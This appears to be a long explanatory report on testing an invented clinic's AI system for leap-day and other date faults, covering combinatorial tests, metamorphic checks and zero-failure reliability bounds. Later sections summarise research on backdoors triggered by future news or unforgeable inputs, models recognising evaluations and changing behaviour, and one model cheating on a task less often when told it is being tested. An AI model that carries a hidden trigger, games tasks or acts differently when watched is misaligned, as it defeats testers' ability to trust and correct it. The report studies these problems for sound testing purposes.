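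Whether testing all pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) collects evidence from several kinds of software. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. For the Remote Agent, a planning system on a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs found more than 80% of two classes of planning fault but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces.

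NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions, but notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect. For the clinic, covering every combination of four conditions takes at least 4^4 = 256 tests. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the practical number may be two or three times the minimum, which would be up to about 770 tests here and take just over two hours.

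The evidence probably makes the rule look stronger than it is. The recall study covered 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, but only 109 reports had enough detail to count the conditions. Failures that need many conditions are hard to reproduce, so they are more likely to be among the other 233. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events. The method also offers little protection against a backdoor whose trigger is not on the list.

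Applying the rule to trained models further assumes that a model which handles one input correctly will also handle similar inputs correctly. Testers normally divide a large range of inputs into classes and test one member of each. In a booking program, one Tuesday in June may well represent another. But the class "medical question" covers an enormous number of possible messages, and the assistant may answer one wording well and another badly.

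*M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, shows that what testers can guarantee also depends on how they divide up the conditions. Suppose the clinic treats the patient's message as one condition with 12 values, made from four topics and three lengths. To cover all pairs with four dates, it must try every message on every date, which takes 48 tests. If it treats topic and length as separate conditions, 16 tests also cover all pairs, but they leave most combinations of date, topic and length untested. The researchers kept results for a complete set of combinations to see which failures the shorter lists missed.

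Other researchers have applied covering arrays inside the models. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, which generates inputs until it has covered combinations of activity among a network's neurons (its small computing units). This may take a great deal of computation for large models, and *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that covering more neurons does not reliably find more defects. *TestifAI* (2026) reports that earlier uses of covering arrays in deep learning aimed to vary the inputs and did not model how conditions interact. The clinic would do better to vary conditions it can name and check the answers.

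Some combinations are impossible, such as 29 February in 2027. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) covers lists built under such constraints and names several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT. It also discusses ordering tests when there is time to run only some of them, which is useful before a deadline.

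### Deciding what counts as correct

For each test, the clinic also needs an expected-result rule. In the simplest case, the rule is a known output, which is how NIST's *Our Research Program* describes a test oracle. For example, the booking program must return 7 March as the date one week after 29 February 2028. For a check-up one year later, 28 February and 1 March 2029 are both defensible. The clinic has to pick one and put it in the specification, because otherwise two testers could judge the same output differently. Suppose it picks 28 February.

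When many outputs are acceptable, a tester can check a property that all of them share. For example, without knowing the right price, a tester can check that exactly one price list applies on every date. A similar check would have exposed the gap in Iowa's licences.

The assistant's medical advice has no single correct wording, but a tester can compare one answer with another. A *metamorphic test* changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then checks for that effect. The clinic can change only the date in the prompt and require the same medical advice. Suppose a patient reports a high fever and a stiff neck, and the assistant tells her to go to hospital immediately when the date is 28 February, but to rest and call next week when it is 29 February. The two answers cannot both be right, and the tester can see this without knowing which is wrong.

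Replies to the same message will vary in wording even on the same date, so the tester should run each message several times on each date. The tester then records only the points that matter in each reply, such as how urgently the patient needs care, which medicine to take and how much. For example, 19 of 20 replies dated 28 February might send the patient to hospital, but only 11 of 20 dated 29 February. If the date had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

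A metamorphic test can't detect an error that is the same on both dates, so an assistant that recommends the same dangerous dose each time will pass. The clinic therefore also needs some questions for which a clinician has written down what a safe answer must contain.

A faulty system can pass a test if the rule for correct behaviour is too weak, as happened when Microsoft repaired Azure in 2012. Seven groups of servers had been partway through an update, and engineers prepared a separate repair for them. They tried it on one server, where the virtual machines started and appeared healthy, but nobody checked whether those machines could reach the network. They could not, because the repair package contained two incompatible components. Microsoft then installed the package on all seven groups at once and disconnected every virtual machine in them, including those that had been working. When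 engineers tested a corrected package less than an hour later, they also checked the network connection.

A rule for correct behaviour can also repeat the program's own mistake. Neumann describes an airline whose billing program calculated the length of aircraft rentals by subtracting the first date from the last, so it counted a rental from 1 to 3 March as two days instead of three. Testers who worked out the expected bills by the same subtraction would have approved every bill.

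The opposite mistake is a false positive, where the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. If the price of a vaccination rises on 1 March, the assistant should quote different prices on 29 February and 1 March. A rule that requires identical answers would report a failure, and staff who changed the assistant to satisfy the rule would make it quote the wrong price on at least one of those dates.

Medical advice can also legitimately depend on the date. If a patient had stitches put in on 22 February and asks when they should come out, the reply should account for the days since then. For such messages, the tester can move today's date and the date of the stitches by the same number of days. The time between them stays the same, so the advice about how much longer to wait should not change.

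### The clinic's test list

The clinic can now rank its conditions by how much harm a failure would do and how easily testers can simulate them. The ratings below are judgements about this invented clinic, and another clinic might reasonably choose different ones.

| Condition to test | Expected-result rule | Harm | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions dated 28 February, 29 February and 1 March 2028, with four wordings of the date line | Same urgency, medicine and dose, unless the date properly matters | High | Easy: edit the prompt |
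| Certificate expiry | Renewal takes effect before the old certificate expires | High | Easy: read the date |
| Medical guidance that changed after the training cut-off | Reply contains the points a clinician has listed | High | Moderate: someone must write the questions |
| Retirement of the hosted model | Messages reach staff, and any successor passes the whole list | High | Partly easy: block access now, but test the successor only once it is available |
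| Yearly check-ups and ten-year boosters booked on 29 February 2028 | Dates are 28 February 2029 and 28 February 2038 | Medium | Easy: use a copy of the booking program |
| Opening hours and prices on 29 February | Exactly one entry applies | Medium | Easy: check the tables |
| Clock changes, 28 February 2027 and 31 December 2028 | No missing, repeated or impossible dates | Medium | Moderate: move every clock together |
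| Risk scores on days 60, 61 and 366 | Change no greater than between ordinary neighbouring days | Low | Easy: change one input |
| Unusual attendance in February | Scores match the share of patients who actually miss appointments | Low | Hard: the data do not exist yet |

The clinic should start with the high-harm conditions that are easy to simulate. For the assistant, the tester can use the 24-test covering array to vary the messages and settings, and run each test on all three dates.

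A condition that is hard to simulate may still need early attention. The clinic can ask the model's supplier for a retirement date long before there is a successor to test. It cannot get attendance records for February 2028 in advance, but a wrong risk score does limited harm here, so staff can compare scores with actual attendance during the month.

The opening hours and check-up calculations also move up the order, because bookings made six months ahead bring their deadline forward to August 2027.

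## Simulating a date and testing every case

Testers can simulate most of the conditions at the top of the clinic's list by changing a date, but in an AI system the date usually appears in several places. If testers change it in only some of those places, they may find faults that will never occur in service or miss faults that will.

### Running a clock-forward test

Before 2000, some companies stopped whole plants to set their clocks forward. The clinic can test a copy of its system while the real one keeps running. Suppose staff start before opening time on Monday 1 March 2027. They would work through seven steps:

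1. *Copy the system in isolation.* Put the booking program, the records and both models' software on separate machines. Block outgoing texts, emails and payments, so that no patient gets a reminder about an invented appointment. Replace patients' names and contact details. Turn off automatic time synchronisation, which would reset the clock to the real date.
2. *Freeze the versions.* Record the exact version of every program and model, with the assistant's instructions and settings. Ask the supplier for a fixed version of the assistant's model, because a general product name may come to mean a different model halfway through the tests.
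3. *Save the starting state,* so that every run can begin from the same records.
4. *Run the tests on the real date.* If a case already fails on 1 March 2027, the leap day is not the cause.
5. *Move every date together.* This covers the clock, the stored records, the certificates, any search results the assistant uses and the date in its prompt.
6. *Run before, across and after the date.* Start late on 28 February 2028 and leave the system running through midnight, through a full working day and into 1 March. Then start it afresh on 29 February, since Azure's 2012 fault affected only newly created machines. Do the same for 31 December 2028, the 366th day.
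7. *Restore.* Go back to the saved state instead of just turning the clock back. The copy now contains appointments, log entries and certificates from 2028, which can cause failures of their own in 2027. Check that no test records have reached the live database.

### When the dates disagree

Step 5 is the hardest to get right. If staff move the clock to 29 February 2028 but leave the records unchanged, every patient's last visit will be more than a year ago. The booking program will list everyone as overdue for a yearly check-up, and the risk-score model will only receive gaps of 366 days or more since the last visit. Any odd scores could come from those long gaps instead of the leap day.

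Staff can avoid this by moving the visit dates forward too. A shift of 364 days works well because it is exactly 52 weeks, so no visit lands on a weekend, when the clinic was closed. Birth dates should stay as they are, because the patients will be a year older. But a shift writes the new dates straight into the records, so the booking program never has to calculate them. Running the copy forward through a year of invented visits is slower, but it can also expose errors that build up in the records.

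A certificate that is valid in March 2027 may well have expired by February 2028. If it has, encrypted connections will fail as soon as the tester sets the clock forward, and the tester will learn nothing about the software that depends on them. The failure is a warning only if nobody plans to renew the certificate. Testers can install temporary certificates that are valid on the simulated date and test the renewal separately.

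If another company hosts the assistant's model, the clinic cannot set that company's clock. The company's certificate may also appear expired to a machine set to 2028. In that case, the copy needs a small relay program that stays on the real date and passes messages between the copy and the model.

The supplier may also add its own date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with an empty system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's message). The model still had the current date because OpenAI's servers inserted it. The clinic's assistant could receive 29 February 2028 from the booking program and 1 March 2027 from its supplier, and a tester cannot remove the second date.

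A model that the clinic runs on its own machines can have the opposite problem. Many such models come with a template, code that arranges the messages for the model and often inserts the date from the computer's clock. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined eleven widely used testing toolkits and found that none fixes this date by default, so the same test can send a different prompt each day. They recommend fixing the date, logging it and reporting it with the results.

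Search results are hard to simulate for a future date because the pages for 2028 do not exist yet. If the assistant looks up flu advice during the test, it may find last winter's guidance and repeat it. If a tester marks that answer as a failure, the fault lies in the simulation rather than the assistant. Staff can give the assistant a small set of suitably dated pages written for the test, but they have to guess what the real pages will contain.

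### How a stated date changes a model's answers

Even when all the dates agree, changing them can alter answers that should not depend on the date. Zahran and colleagues tested six models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on four standard benchmarks. They changed only the date in the prompt and used settings that removed random variation. When they switched between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% in this way. Overall scores typically moved by only about 2 percentage points, because most gains and losses cancelled out.

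This complicates the clinic's plan to ask the same medical questions on 28 and 29 February. If the assistant behaved like those models, about 9 of 200 answers would switch between acceptable and unacceptable even without a leap-day fault. Testers therefore also need to count how many answers switch between two ordinary neighbouring days, such as 22 and 23 February, because the results would suggest a leap-day fault only if clearly more answers switched between 28 and 29 February.

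Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models on the dates of 2024. Accuracy was up to 6 percentage points higher on the best date than on the worst for multiple-choice questions, and up to 14 points higher for mathematics. These gaps compare extremes, so a typical pair of dates would differ by less. They found no date that was consistently good or bad. Two models' scores moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. Rewording the system prompt changed one model's accuracy about as much as changing the date did.

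Most of this variation, then, seems to have little to do with time. Changing the date changes the text slightly, and models are sensitive to small changes in their text. The study is also weaker evidence about leap days than it appears, because the researchers put the number of runs needed to cover a year at 365. Since 2024 had 366 days, it is unclear whether they included 29 February. Zahran and colleagues did include it when they compared the effects of all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026. They found that the month mattered most for the Llama models, and the year for Mistral and gpt-oss.

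A stated date can have a much larger effect when the correct answer depends on it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on a 2025 reform in Vietnam that merged provinces and wards. On one set of 80 wards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named only the old unit in 6% of its answers. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, before the reform, every model tested named only the old unit in 80% to 100% of answers.

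The position of the date also mattered. For GPT-6, an "as of" date in the question produced 74 percentage points fewer old-only answers than today's date in the system prompt. The clinic's testers should therefore put the simulated date exactly where the booking program will put the real one. If they type it into the patient's message instead, the answers they get may differ from those patients will receive.

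### When a sweep is possible

Setting a system's clock forward tests only the dates somebody thought to try. Testing every case can also find a fault on a date nobody suspected, but whether this is possible depends on the number of cases and how long each one takes.

Suppose the clinic's risk-score model has only three inputs, all whole numbers. Age runs from 0 to 120, which is 121 values. The day of the year has 366 values, and the days since the last visit run from 0 to 3,650, which is 3,651 values. The number of cases is

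121 × 366 × 3,651 = 161,688,186.

If each case takes a thousandth of a second, one computer can test them all in about 45 hours. Some cases are absurd, such as a newborn who last visited ten years ago, but testing them is simpler than removing them.

Even this range falls short of ten years because it ignores leap days. Ten years include two or three of them, so they last 3,652 or 3,653 days. A sweep that stops at 3,650 days therefore misses a patient who returns after exactly ten years.

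The sweep also needs a rule that a computer can use to check each of the 162 million scores. One such rule is that each score must be a valid probability. Another is that, for each of the 441,771 combinations of age and time since the last visit, the score must change no more from day 365 to day 366 than it does between ordinary neighbouring days. If the model passes, the clinic knows that day 366 causes no sudden jump anywhere in the range, but not whether the scores are accurate. If anyone retrains the model, the clinic has to repeat the sweep.

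Extra inputs soon make a sweep impossible. Six more inputs with 100 values each would multiply the number of cases by a trillion (100^6), and the same computer would need about 5 billion years to test them all.

The clinic can test the assistant on every date from 2027 to 2036, a total of 3,653 days, but not with every possible message. If testers write 200 scenarios and run each one five times on every date, they need 3,653 × 200 × 5 = 3,653,000 runs. At ten seconds each, these would take 423 days in sequence, or about eight and a half days with 50 running at once.

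Suppliers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model processes. If the clinic's supplier charges $1 per million tokens for input and $5 per million for output, a run with 1,500 tokens of input and 300 of output costs $0.003, and the whole sweep costs about $11,000. Prices vary widely between models, and with a model five times as expensive, the sweep would cost about $55,000.

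The full sweep would be a poor use of money if 29 February 2028 were the main concern, because only 1,000 of the 3,653,000 runs would use that date. Five runs per scenario are also very few, since a failure that occurs one time in ten has about a 59% chance of not appearing in any of them. The clinic could instead run each scenario 100 times on each of five dates: 28 February, 29 February, 1 March and two ordinary neighbouring days. That would take 100,000 runs and cost $300. The full sweep is worth considering if the clinic also wants to look for quirks on dates nobody has listed.

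Neither plan covers the messages that patients might write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long. A computer testing a billion prompts every second since the universe began would have covered about 4 × 10^26. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but there are also far too many sensible ones to test. With just ten reasonable choices for each token, there would be 10^100. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, and describes the company's tests as proxies.

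### Dates without events

A tester can tell a model that it is February 2028 but cannot supply the news from that month. This matters if news triggers a latent fault. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) found that models could, when asked, distinguish events before their training cut-off from events after it. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, separated past from future events with 90% accuracy.

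They then trained models with backdoors that activated when the prompt contained news headlines from after the cut-off. Such a trigger suits an attacker because developers train and test a model mostly on text about past events, so the backdoor stays inactive until the model is in use.

Changing the date line may not activate this kind of backdoor. Price and colleagues found that adjusting a model's internal representation of the date changed how often their backdoors activated, but the experiments with verb tenses suggest that a date in the prompt may not change that representation much. Van Adrichem and colleagues also trained models on text with shifted years, which made the verb tenses match the intended year in only one of eight models.

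The clinic can still test for part of this condition. If the assistant's training data ends in June 2026, it will lack eight months of real news by March 2027. Testers can include some of that news in prompts and see whether the answers change. They can also invent headlines for 2028. The model cannot look up whether an invented headline is true, but it may treat an implausible one differently from real news. Neither method will find a backdoor that waits for a particular event that hasn't happened yet.

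A trigger based on news can also misfire. If it were only as accurate as the probes, and its errors were equally common for past and future headlines, it would mistake about one in ten past headlines for future ones, so testers who used many old headlines would have a good chance of seeing the fault before the deadline. Price and colleagues describe their models as modest in scale, and a larger model might make fewer of these errors.

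### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. A test that sets the clock forward may be especially easy to recognise. If an assistant's prompt gives the date as 29 February 2028 but its search results all end in March 2027, the mismatch is a clue. OpenAI reports that newer models are better at spotting invented data and inconsistent tool responses, so they may recognise a test that seemed realistic to earlier models.

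*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each record was. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

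These scores show what models can do when someone asks them. During an ordinary task, a model may never consider the question, or may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. This shows that the models represent the two kinds of prompt differently, though the difference might partly reflect the prompts' style. Anthropic described evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and "not always verbalized".

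In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) respect warnings, and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, although people often assume that a model which recognises a test will behave better than usual and make the results look too good. Infobae's news report on the study, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), puts the gap at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

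The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Infobae reports that attempts which correctly identified the purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the task succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen also experimented with telling the models about the test. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose and naming a wrong one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, however, so some of the original gap may come from differences between the tasks.

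*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another experiment, in which a model cheated less when told it was being tested, as people usually expect. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

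Developers have begun to look inside models for this effect. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the conversations from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice that it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says very little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's results.

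The effect may also be small in many cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. The direction and size of the effect vary between models and tasks, so the clinic cannot correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount.

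Testers can measure how their own assistant's answers change when it is told it is being tested. They could run the same leap-day questions unchanged, then with a line announcing a test, and then with a line stating the test's purpose. If the medical advice changes, they should not trust the original results as a guide to 29 February. Unchanged advice would be mildly reassuring, though a model that had already recognised the test might ignore the extra line.

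### Tests built from real use

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Developers take users' conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often the new model misbehaves and use that to predict its behaviour after release. The researchers tried the method on four GPT-5 series models. For GPT-5.4, they made the predictions before they knew the outcome, and found them informative.

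The replayed conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, GPT-5.2 classified OpenAI's existing tests as tests 99.72% of the time, but classified the replayed conversations as tests only 5.12% of the time. It classified real use as a test at nearly the same rate, 5.38%.

The clinic could replay its own patients' messages, with permission and with names removed. Messages from Tuesday 2 March 2027 would suit a simulation of Tuesday 29 February 2028, because the dates are 52 weeks apart, so remarks such as "since Sunday" still make sense. If the clinic has kept the messages that patients sent to its receptionists on 29 February 2024, it also has real questions from a leap day.

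Replay is weaker for testing the leap day, because nobody has had a conversation in February 2028. The tester has to change the date in recorded conversations, and may have to invent matching replies from the booking program. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can detect inconsistencies in invented tool responses even when the conversation itself is real. Replay results are therefore most convincing for the ordinary dates on which the messages were sent, and results for the leap day need as much caution as those of any other simulation.

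### Conditions that nobody can produce

A tester can simulate 29 February 2028 because anyone can write a false date. Other conditions are easy to recognise but impossible to fake. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an example that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes.

A proposed pair of factors is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding those factors from 8,633 alone takes longer. For a number as large as RSA-2048, a computer can multiply the two factors almost instantly, but Christiano's example assumes that nobody can yet find them.

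Suppose a model does something harmful only when a message contains the two factors of RSA-2048. Developers cannot write that message, so no test they run will cause the failure. If someone works out the factors years later and publishes them, anyone can cause the failure by pasting them into a message.

The example is a problem for adversarial training, in which a second program searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and developers then train the model to behave well on those inputs. The search fails even if the second program is as capable as the model, because finding the factors is harder than recognising them, which is all the model has to do.

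The rule is contrived, and a present-day language model probably could not multiply two 309-digit numbers without help, though a model that can run programs could do so easily. In a more ordinary example, a program might accept the time only from an outside service that attaches a digital signature, which the program can check but a tester cannot forge. The tester can find that check in a conventional program's code and switch it off for the test, but a trained model has no such line of code to switch off.

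To get around this problem, Christiano suggested letting the searching program describe an input instead of producing it. "A message that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a clear description, even if nobody can write the message. The developers could not run the model on such a message, so they would have to work out from the model's internals what it would do.

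## What a run of passed tests says about rare failures

Testers who can't run every possible case have to infer from the ones they run how the system would do on the rest. Suppose the clinic tests the assistant once on each of 3,000 messages, drawn at random from those its patients sent over the past year, and sees no failures. The assistant may be faultless, but one that fails on one message in 10,000 would also pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time (0.9999^3000).

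### The highest failure rate a clean run allows

Let p be the probability that the assistant fails on a randomly drawn message. If the tests are independent, it passes two in a row with probability (1 − p)^2 and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The *upper bound* at 95% confidence is the value of p that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

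(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound on p is roughly 3/n. For 3,000 passes, this approximation gives 0.1%, and the exact formula gives 0.0998%.

The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of test runs of this length would have no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires an estimate, made before testing, of how likely each rate was. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6 divided by the number of passes, instead of 3 divided by that number, so 3,000 passes support only a rate below about 0.15%.

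How much a failure rate matters depends on the volume of use. If each of the 200 clinics that share the software receives 200 messages a day, they receive 40,000 a day in total. The last three columns show the average number of failures a day if the true rate equaled the bound.

| Tests passed, none failed | Upper bound (95%) | At 200 messages a day | At 40,000 a day | At 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
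| 100 | 2.95% | 5.9 | 1,181 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.6 | 120 | 2,990 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.2 | 40 | 998 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.02 | 4 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000999% | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 1 |

A bound of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million passes. At the $0.003 per run assumed earlier, these would cost only about $9,000. Finding enough messages would be harder, because a clinic that receives 200 a day would need 41 years to collect 3 million. A person or program would also have to judge all the replies.

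Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model that fails on one in a million queries will still fail once a day on average if it receives a million queries a day. About 37% of days would have no failure, and some would have more than one. People query language models billions of times a day, and a billion queries at the same rate would produce about a thousand failures.

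### When the formula doesn't apply

The formula uses the number of independent random draws, which can easily be smaller than testers think. If the clinic runs 200 scenarios 15 times each, it has 3,000 passes but only 200 different messages. A fault that always appears with certain messages had only 200 chances to appear, so the bound on the share of such messages is 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Even that figure is doubtful if the testers wrote the scenarios themselves, since they will have left out any cases they didn't think of.

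The bound also covers only failures that the expected-result rule can detect. If the clinic's rule detects four out of five failures, 3,000 passes support an upper bound of about 0.125% on the true failure rate.

The bound also fails if testers run several batches and report only a clean one. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% will, by luck, pass every test in about one of every 20 batches of 3,000, so a team that keeps drawing new batches will eventually get a clean one. If a single test in the batch fails, the honest course is to report it. The bound then rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests.

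### Faults that wait for a date

The formula assumes that future use will resemble the sample, which is false for a fault triggered by a date. Three million passes on messages dated March 2027 would provide no more evidence about a leap-day fault than 3,000.

Randomly sampling dates as well as messages will often miss a fault that only a few dates trigger. If one of the 3,653 dates from 2027 to 2036 triggers a fault and testers choose 300 at random, they will miss it with probability 3,353/3,653, or about 92%. A leap-day fault could appear on three of those dates (in 2028, 2032 and 2036), but testers would still miss it about 77% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault on a single date, they would have to test 3,471 dates, only 182 fewer than all of them.

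After 300 clean dates, the formula gives an upper bound of just under 1% on the share of faulty dates. The bound is correct, since one faulty date in 3,653 is only 0.03%, but it is not very reassuring. A random fault that made the assistant fail on one message in 3,653 would cause about 11 failures a day across the 200 clinics, so someone would probably notice within the first week. A fault triggered by a single date could have the same average rate over ten years, yet it might cause no failures for more than a year and then 40,000 in one day, with every copy failing together.

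The clinic can avoid the problem for a known date by fixing the date and sampling only the messages. If it runs 3,000 randomly drawn messages with every date set to 29 February 2028 and sees no failures, the 0.1% bound applies to that simulated day. How well the bound applies to the real day depends on how closely the simulation matches it.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

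Engineers encountered this limit on testing long before language models existed. Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, it would still take 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that requirements for ultrahigh dependability often lie near or beyond the limit of what engineers can do. Demonstrating that a system meets such a requirement is usually harder than meeting it, so a system may be good enough without anyone being able to show it. In a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they explain that the one-in-a-billion figure prompted their 1993 paper.

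Building two programs separately and using one to check the other reduces the testing needed only if testers can show that the programs fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 10,000 uses, a rate testers can establish with about 30,000 tests of each program. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail together only once in 100 million uses. But two teams can easily mishandle the same difficult case, such as a leap day. Ruling out such shared failures by testing the pair takes about 300 million tests, as many as a single program with the same target would need.

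In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars have a death rate no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, a fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the developer updated the software during that time, the earlier miles would be evidence about an older version.

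These results rule out only claims of extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest", and a rate of one failure in 1,000 messages is modest in this sense. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

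In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers should still measure reliability where they can. He shows that measuring it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Safety standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Adding evidence from outside the tests

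The zero-failure formula uses only the test results. An auditor may also know that reviewers found no calendar mistakes in the booking program's code, or that an earlier version ran for years without trouble. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with the test results by starting from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing.

The conclusion an auditor draws from passed tests depends heavily on the choice of prior. If an auditor treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 3,000 passes the probability that the next 3,000 tests will also pass is 3,001/6,001, or about one half. Few auditors could justify choosing one complete prior over all the others.

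Conservative Bayesian methods ask for less. The auditor states only a single prior confidence, θ, that the program has no relevant fault at all. For everything else, the method assumes the worst case that fits this statement. To support the claim that the failure rate is at most b, the worst case puts all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a rate just above b. A program with that rate would make the claim false, but it would be more likely to pass the tests than one with any higher rate. After n passes, the auditor's confidence in the claim is at least

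θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n).

Suppose an auditor wants 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is at most 0.1%. An auditor who starts out 90% confident that the program is faultless needs 747 passed tests. One who starts at 50% needs 2,943, almost the same as the 2,995 given by the ordinary formula, and one who starts at 10% needs 5,140.

These methods answer the 1993 objections only as far as good evidence supports the prior. An auditor might justify a 90% prior for a short calendar routine after a careful review or a mathematical proof. That figure would be hard to justify for the assistant, because nobody can check its weights in either way. Tests that use today's date also don't change the auditor's confidence about a leap-day fault, so any such confidence has to come from the prior or from tests with a simulated date.

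### Forecasting from the worst messages

These calculations use only the number of passes and failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measure how close each passed test came to failing. Because a language model's replies vary, each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that goes wrong in one reply out of 1,000 will nearly always pass a single test, but it still adds to the risk once the system is in use.

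Much of that risk comes from the few worst queries. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. To see how the forecast works, suppose the clinic measures 1,000 messages and finds that the worst message in 100 typically gets a bad reply one time in 10,000 (10^−4), and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 1,000 (10^−3). The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of messages grows tenfold. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, it will be 2.25 for the worst message in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which would get a bad reply about 2% of the time.

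The researchers fitted their trend to the ten highest values in each sample. In one set of experiments, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to get Anthropic's Claude models to explain how to produce it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence instead of sampling thousands of replies.

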